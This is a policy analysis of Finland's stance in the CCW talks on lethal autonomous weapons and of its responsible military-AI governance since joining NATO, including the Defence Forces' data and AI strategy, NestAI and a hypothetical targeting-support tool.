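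In 2022 Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed the two-tier approach in a working paper. The approach was a retreat from the 2019 aim, because it would regulate most weapons that use AI rather than ban them. It was also easier to reconcile with having a modern army.

Finland voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on LAWS in 2023 and 2024. Creutz reported that the 2024 resolution passed with 166 votes, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea voting against. The Baltic states, Poland and Romania have abstained in votes on LAWS, probably to preserve their military options against Russia. Finland had the same reason to abstain but voted in favour. However, its votes committed it to little, because the resolutions mostly refer the matter back to the CCW.

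Finland took a bigger step when it supported Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), along with 38 other CCW parties and three observer states. These states called the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and said they were ready to negotiate within the CCW. All five Nordic countries joined, but none of the Baltic states did. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* pointed out that the United Kingdom was also absent, although it prefers the CCW as a forum.

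The statement endorsed the two-tier approach and noted growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This idea fits Finland's mission framework well because the amount of control can depend on the target and the surroundings. The 42 states did not say the instrument had to be legally binding, so Finland could sign without settling that question.

### Who has to join

Finland mainly argues that an agreement should include as many states as possible, including those that develop, produce and use autonomous weapons, because otherwise it would have little effect in practice. In 2024 it said the instrument could be politically or legally binding. It supported the CCW as the forum, and Finland (2025) repeated to a General Assembly committee that the CCW was "the right forum".

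The argument depends on two further assumptions. The first is that states with advanced weapons are more likely to join if the legal form stays open. Creutz thinks soft law would make more progress with the great powers than hard regulation. The second is that an agreement without those states would achieve little, or would even put its members at a disadvantage. For Finland, Russia's absence would matter most, because a treaty that bound Finland but not Russia would limit weapons on only one side of their border.

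Finland has already acted on this concern with landmines, leaving the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (the Ottawa Convention) on 10 January 2026. Parliament had approved the withdrawal by 157 votes to 18, according to Counter-IED Report's *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*. In *Universalizing the Convention* (2025), the Finnish government cited Russia's war against Ukraine and Finland's long border with Russia, and argued that Finland could not strengthen its defence sufficiently without anti-personnel mines. It had told the General Assembly committee that Russia was not a party to the ban and that Finland would keep its mines in storage in peacetime.

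Counter-IED Report's *Finland* relayed Amnesty International's objection that mines are inherently indiscriminate. Finland replied to such concerns by promising to respect its other obligations under international humanitarian law and to remain in the CCW, which restricts how states may use mines without banning them all. It has also stayed out of the treaty banning cluster munitions, attending meetings only as an observer. Finland seems more comfortable with rules on how to use a weapon than with a complete ban that its neighbour ignores.

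Campaigners draw a different lesson from the landmine and cluster munitions bans, which both came about outside the CCW and without the agreement of the largest military powers. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and many supporters of a treaty would negotiate it outside the CCW if necessary. Such a treaty binds its members immediately and can make a weapon less acceptable in countries that have not joined. It can also affect companies and alliances, since members may refuse to make, buy or host the weapon.

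Campaigners also argue against waiting, because autonomous weapons will be hard to remove once armies have built their plans around them. Consensus affects the content of the rules as well as their legal force. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. That would be a much weaker rule, because a commander can act in good faith while knowing very little about what the weapon will attack.

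The landmine withdrawals weaken the campaigners' case, since they show that states can leave a treaty when they most want the weapon. Finland's argument also has a problem, because leaving the legal form open might win over a government that dislikes treaties, but not one that rejects any new rules. According to Creutz, Russia opposes both hard and soft law on LAWS.

Creutz also criticised Finland for not stating clearly where it stands on a potential treaty. The vagueness is at least partly deliberate, since Finland has openly said it would accept either form. But other governments can't tell whether Finland would join a binding treaty that Russia rejected.

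### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group finished its work early on 5 September 2026 by adopting a report containing elements of an instrument. The report kept the two-tier approach, but several governments thought it was too weak. By then, Automated Decision Research had counted 76 states that supported negotiations based on the group's text, including 70 CCW parties, a majority of the convention's members.

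The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held days later, shows a difference among the Nordic countries. Norway said its priority was a mandate to negotiate. Sweden welcomed the report and wanted to build on it, but did not explicitly call for negotiations in its opening statement. Finland did not speak in that debate, but the EU said on behalf of all its member states that they remained committed to building on the result.

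The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that has criticised the opponents of negotiations, but his account gives the most detail on how the text changed. A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Halfway through the conference, 98 states favoured binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

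The majority then made a series of concessions. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the delegates discussed a "framework protocol", then a protocol, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. Around two on Saturday morning, the text still called for negotiations on an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to this phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

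The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that they planned to draft it over the next two years. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding, and a future CCW meeting could adopt it as a protocol only by consensus.

The loss of the phrase on prohibitions and restrictions matters more than the change of verb. States can draft a treaty without calling their meetings negotiations, but without that phrase the mandate does not guarantee either of Finland's two tiers. An instrument that only restated existing law would satisfy the mandate.

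Finland got part of what it had asked for. The talks continue in its preferred forum, with Russia and the United States taking part, and the legal form remains open. If the drafters restore the two tiers and the major powers accept them, Finland's patience will have been worthwhile. However, the conference's outcome also supports the campaigners' main complaint about the CCW. The majority first gave up binding force, but this concession did not save the reference to prohibitions.

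Negotiating outside the CCW would remove the Russian and American vetoes, but it would not make either country join. Willing states could draft a treaty separately while continuing to talk in the CCW. Creutz warned that parallel talks might duplicate work and drive away the most advanced military powers, but also thought new approaches would be worth pursuing if the CCW failed.

The final bargaining took place in private, so it is hard to tell which concessions Finland supported. Finland has not said what it would do if the next two years produce no rules, or only a summary of existing law. If other European states then start their own treaty talks, Finland will have to decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons that Russia has not accepted.

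## Responsible military AI in Finland's defence since it joined NATO

Any rules from the Geneva talks will cover only a small part of military AI, because most of it is not used to fire weapons. Armies use AI to sort sensor data, plan supplies of fuel and spare parts, and help headquarters compare plans. European AI law does not cover these uses either, because of its military exemptions. Besides general law, the rules for them are mostly voluntary principles that governments call responsible use.

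Responsible military use of AI means that armed forces use it lawfully, identifiable people answer for the results, systems perform their intended tasks reliably, and humans can intervene when a system fails. These conditions apply equally to logistics software and missiles. A ban, by contrast, prohibits a type of weapon no matter how carefully soldiers would use it. A government can therefore promote responsible use while opposing any treaty on autonomous weapons, as the United States has done. Finland supports both responsible use and the limits in its two-tier approach.

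### Before membership

Finland first worked on military AI through the EU. In May 2019 it sponsored a discussion paper on digitalisation and AI in defence with Estonia, France, Germany and the Netherlands. EU defence ministers then discussed AI at their informal meeting in Helsinki in late August, but they take no formal decisions at such meetings.

A year later, the Finnish Ministry of Defence published its own guidelines, *Strategic guidelines for developing AI-solutions* (2020). It wrote that "support intelligence" would often be a better term than artificial intelligence, because the systems of the time performed only narrow, predetermined tasks. It expected AI to be most useful where people had too much information to process or too little time. The defence administration had traditionally bought finished products, but the ministry thought that for AI it would need its own expertise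 and new partners. It considered governance and competence more important than the technology itself.

Reaktor, the consultancy that helped to write the guidelines, sorts military AI into three groups by ethical sensitivity in its account of the work, *The Finnish Defence Forces*. Most applications need only the same checks as any administrative software that handles sensitive data, such as checks for discrimination. More complex applications fall into a grey area and need a thorough legal and ethical review. Lethal autonomous weapons are the most sensitive group.

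This grouping is practical because a payroll program doesn't need the same review as a missile. But a tool can change groups without any change to its code. A program that counts vehicles in photographs for an intelligence report might need only a light check, but it would need a thorough review if a brigade began sending its results to the artillery. Reaktor's account doesn't cover who would notice the change, how much autonomy the Defence Forces may accept, or which officer is responsible for a mistake. Reaktor also delivered a 50-page report of its conclusions and a short public statement, so outsiders probably saw only part of the reasoning.

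### What NATO membership added

When Finland joined NATO in April 2023, it took on six principles that the allies had adopted in October 2021:

- **Lawfulness:** allies develop and use AI in line with national and international law, including international humanitarian law.
- **Responsibility and accountability:** people exercise appropriate judgment and care, and a human is clearly responsible.
- **Explainability and traceability:** people can understand a system well enough to review it.
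- **Reliability:** each system has a well-defined use, and allies test it for that use throughout its life.
- **Governability:** people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.
- **Bias mitigation:** allies try to reduce unintended bias in systems and data.

NATO's AI principles are soft law. An ally faces no NATO penalty for ignoring them, and the word "appropriate" lets each country decide how much judgment is enough. When the allies revised their AI strategy in July 2024, they kept the principles, paid more attention to generative AI and set out to build an alliance-wide capacity for testing and evaluation. Testing is the more useful addition, because without it allies have to rely on the seller's claim that a system is reliable.

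Finland also endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. Like NATO's principles, it isn't legally binding, but parts of it are more concrete. Endorsing states agree to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses and to train personnel against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

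Finland backed the outcome documents of the first two summits on responsible military AI, held in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document. The United States and China did not, and it is unconfirmed whether Finland did.

Membership has also brought Finland into NATO's innovation programmes, though its contribution so far has been more in communications than in AI. DIANA, the alliance's innovation accelerator, helps companies develop technology with civilian and military uses. The Finnish research centre VTT takes part, and according to Nordic Defence Sector's *VTT och Millog fördjupar samarbetet inom NATO DIANA* (2026), the maintenance company Millog is contributing sites where companies can test products against defence requirements.

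In June 2025 Defence Minister Antti Häkkänen and five other allies signed a letter of intent on NATO Innovation Ranges, which are meant to help allies field new technology faster. The Finnish range would test next-generation communications. Häkkänen said in the Finnish Ministry of Defence's *Finland prepared to host NATO Innovation Range* (2025) that the war in Ukraine had shown the need to move promising technology to the battlefield as quickly as possible. A test range can both speed up that process and help ensure that the technology is reliable, provided that testers are free to reject products.

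The Finnish Ministry of Defence's *Government Defence Report* (2024) set the direction of defence policy into the 2030s. The government noted that technology is changing quickly but concluded that traditional frontal warfare and large conscript reserves remain important, especially in a long war. On this view, AI and unmanned systems supplement a mass army rather than replace it.

The report also made multi-domain operations the basis for developing the Defence Forces. In these operations, forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks fight together. This helps to explain why Finnish officers now talk so much about data. A ship cannot fire at a target an army drone has found unless the drone's data reaches the ship in time.

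### The data and AI strategy

The Defence Forces presented their data and AI strategy in October 2025. Nordic Defence Sector listed the strategy's six goals, none of which concerns a particular weapon: data-focused leadership, secure information management, information sharing internally and with allies, situational awareness, automation of routine tasks, and uniform management of information from creation to disposal.

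The core of the strategy is data-centric command and control. Lieutenant Colonel Jussi Tuovinen of the Defence Command said in Defence Industry Europe's *Finnish Defence Forces to advance AI capabilities through strategic partnership with NestAI* that it combines structured data with personnel's practical experience. *Tekoälyosaamiskeskus ja digiturvallisuus*, a set of slides from April (Hemminki, 2026), shows how this should work. Sensors and operational systems send data to a common platform. Raw data goes into a shared store, software cleans and processes it, and the results enter a catalogue. Staff with the right permissions can then use them in applications that produce a situational picture, an analysis or a plan.

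Data currently stays in separate branches. A coastal radar's tracks might sit in one system while drone video of the same coast sits in another. Combining them would help a commander see more, sooner, but sharing data also spreads mistakes. If a wrong location enters the catalogue, three applications may repeat it, and a commander could mistake the repetition for confirmation. The Defence Forces therefore need to record where each piece of data came from.

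They have begun with fairly basic work. They interviewed about 40 of their own people about how they managed data, drafted a handbook, and planned to start using its practices in early 2026. The target design follows a NATO reference architecture, which should make it easier to exchange data with allies.

The AI Centre of Excellence, which started work in 2026 under Lieutenant Colonel Petteri Hemminki, is responsible for much of this. Its staff are spread around the country, with a core at the Command Systems School in Riihimäki, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Finland establishes new innovation unit*. Hemminki expects the centre to reach initial operating capability in 2028 and full capability in 2032. The Defence Forces' research institute also has an innovation unit, which looks for solutions that can reach soldiers faster than long-term planning allows.

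The centre's planned functions include piloting, data management, training, and the testing and approval of systems. Hemminki also called for a common development and testing environment, which suggests the centre did not yet have one in April. One research example in the slides is A²Gile, an autonomous ground vehicle for Arctic conditions. The University of Turku handles programming and algorithms, the National Defence University does research, and the Defence Forces' digitalisation programme pays for the pilot.

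Hemminki divided the rules for AI into three parts: a strategy that explains why the Defence Forces use AI, a policy that sets out permitted and prohibited uses, and a governance model that covers roles, impact assessments, risk management and monitoring. The structure is sound, but the slides don't name any prohibited uses.

### Digia, NestAI and the agreement with Estonia

Digia is one of two Finnish companies with prominent roles in the Finnish Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre of Excellence. The software firm has worked with the Defence Forces since 2018 and helps the centre set up its working methods. Digia's *The Finnish Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre of Excellence started its operations* describes the company as a "technology-independent" partner, meaning it isn't supposed to favour any one product.

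NestAI was founded in 2025, and its main product, NestOS, is software for running unmanned vehicles and command systems. The company has grown to about 200 people and raised €100 million from Nokia and the state investment company Tesi in November 2025, according to The Next Web's *Finland's NestAI is building the AI layer Europe's militaries want to own* (2026). That money is investment in the company, not a measure of Defence Forces spending on AI. NestAI has also agreed with the Finnish defence company Patria to combine NestOS with Patria's unmanned aircraft, according to Chomsky's *Patria and NestAI partner to add adaptive AI to unmanned aerial systems*.

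The Finnish and Estonian forces will be the first to try NestAI's own models, one for autonomy in unmanned systems and the other for coordinating forces. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NestAI trains AI models for Europe's defence*, the models are meant to keep systems working when satellite navigation fails, communications break down or sensors give false information. The company trains them on operational data from NestOS and on synthetic data from a digital copy of the terrain on Europe's eastern flank. A model that steers a supply vehicle around a crater mainly raises questions of reliability, but Finland's requirement of a mission framework would apply if the same model also chose what to attack.

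On 30 June 2026 the Finnish Ministry of Defence, the Estonian Defence Forces and NestAI signed a letter of intent on AI research and development. It connects the Finnish AI centre with Estonia's Force Transformation Command and provides for joint development, training and knowledge sharing. Work will begin with adaptive AI, command support, and autonomous and unmanned systems. The partners will choose areas for pilots, then assess the results, and they hope to bring in other countries later.

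The letter contains no financial commitments, according to the Finnish Defence Forces' *Finland and Estonia Launch Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* (2026), and The Next Web noted that it doesn't mention procurement. Major General Viktor Kalnitski of Estonia expected the cooperation to speed up "the responsible adoption of AI", according to EDR Magazine's *Finland and Estonia launch cooperation on artificial intelligence research and development* (2026). The partners announced no common standard for what counts as responsible. Häkkänen put more weight on industry, writing that the work would strengthen defence and create growth opportunities for companies, as quoted in Nordic Defence Sector's *Estonia, Finland and NestAI sign AI cooperation agreement*.

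### A tool that proposes targets

To see what the principles would require, suppose a Finnish brigade has a command-support tool that searches drone images for rocket launchers and proposes them as targets. An officer approves or rejects each proposal, so the tool is not an autonomous weapon.

Lawyers should review targeting software before a brigade uses it. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds Finland, requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal. The better view is that even software that only makes suggestions needs this review, because it affects whom the brigade attacks, though a seller might object that it is not a weapon, means or method of warfare. The lawyers would have to check what the software shows the officer using it, as well as its accuracy. If it showed a close-up of a launcher and cropped out the farmhouse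 next to it, the officer could not judge the likely harm to civilians, even if every identification were correct.

Testing is hard because launchers are rare. Suppose the drones photograph 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are launchers, and the tool finds 90% of the launchers but wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles. It will then propose 45 launchers and about 100 other vehicles. More than two-thirds of its proposals will be wrong, even though the seller could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy. The testers therefore need to measure how often its proposals are right under realistic conditions, including snow, damaged cameras and decoys. Synthetic images can help with rare situations, but the testers also need real images because a flaw in the simulation could distort both the training and the test.

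The officers who approve the proposals have to catch the remaining errors. If the tool makes those 145 proposals in an hour, a single officer has about 25 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to check for civilians. The brigade could add officers, limit the number of proposals, or insert known false targets to see whether the officers notice them. A more accurate tool would not remove the problem, because officers have less reason to look closely at each proposal when nearly all of them are right.

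Accountability requires a log of what the tool proposed, what the officer saw and who approved the attack. Somebody must also answer for the decision to put the tool into service. The brigade should be able to switch the tool off and keep fighting, so its staff have to practise without it.

Peter Sarlin, NestAI's executive chairman, wants systems that "continue to learn after deployment", which would be militarily useful because the enemy changes its vehicles and camouflage. But a learning system can also acquire new errors, and the original review and tests would no longer describe the tool in use. The Defence Forces could require a new test for every significant update, or let the tool learn in a separate copy and release only approved versions. Either method takes time. The Defence Forces could make these decisions during the impact assessments, testing and monitoring that Hemminki plans,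 but his slides set no maximum error rate or minimum time for human review.

### Suppliers, speed and public scrutiny

Jarmala (2026), in *Tutkijat varoittavat Suomea tekoälyriippuvuudesta*, reported researchers' warnings that many of Finland's critical digital services rely on private and often foreign companies, and that risk management was not keeping up. The researchers were concerned with society in general, but the Defence Forces face a similar problem. Their chief digital officer, Tero Solante, called Digia an "indispensable" partner. He meant it as praise, but a supplier that an army cannot do without also has a strong bargaining position when the contract is up for renewal.

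The official position is that the cooperation with Estonia will use open, modular architectures and avoid dependence on a single vendor. The Defence Forces could then replace one company's navigation model without replacing the whole vehicle, but only if another company can supply a replacement and the Defence Forces have the rights to the data and documentation that company would need. Buying from a Finnish company does reduce the risk that a foreign government cuts off access.

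Official statements also emphasise speed. General Janne Jaakkola, the chief of defence, said that the Defence Forces needed to be forerunners and able to react to rapidly changing threats. Hemminki likewise expects AI to speed up decision-making. Delay can be dangerous, because people can die if a warning comes late, and an army that tests a tool for years may field it against equipment the enemy no longer uses. But commanders could use some of the time saved by sorting data faster to check targets rather than attack sooner.

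Two of the eight members of the foreign minister's expert group, its chair Patrik Gayer and Sarlin, came from NestAI. The Finnish Foreign Ministry's *Asiantuntijaryhmä luovutti ulkoministeri Valtoselle raporttinsa Suomen aseman vahvistamiseksi tekoälyn aikakaudella* (2026) calls the group independent. It may well have been independent of the ministry, but both men had a commercial interest in Finnish AI and defence policy. That interest is a reason to seek other opinions before acting on their advice, though it doesn't make the advice wrong, and a country of Finland's size has few AI experts without such ties.

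Outsiders have little information with which to judge the programme itself. The announcements of the strategy, the centre and the Estonian agreement give no budget for military AI. Some secrecy is justified, since Russia could exploit a published list of the conditions in which a targeting tool fails. But the Defence Forces could publish the rules for approving a system and most of the list of prohibited uses without revealing how well any system works.
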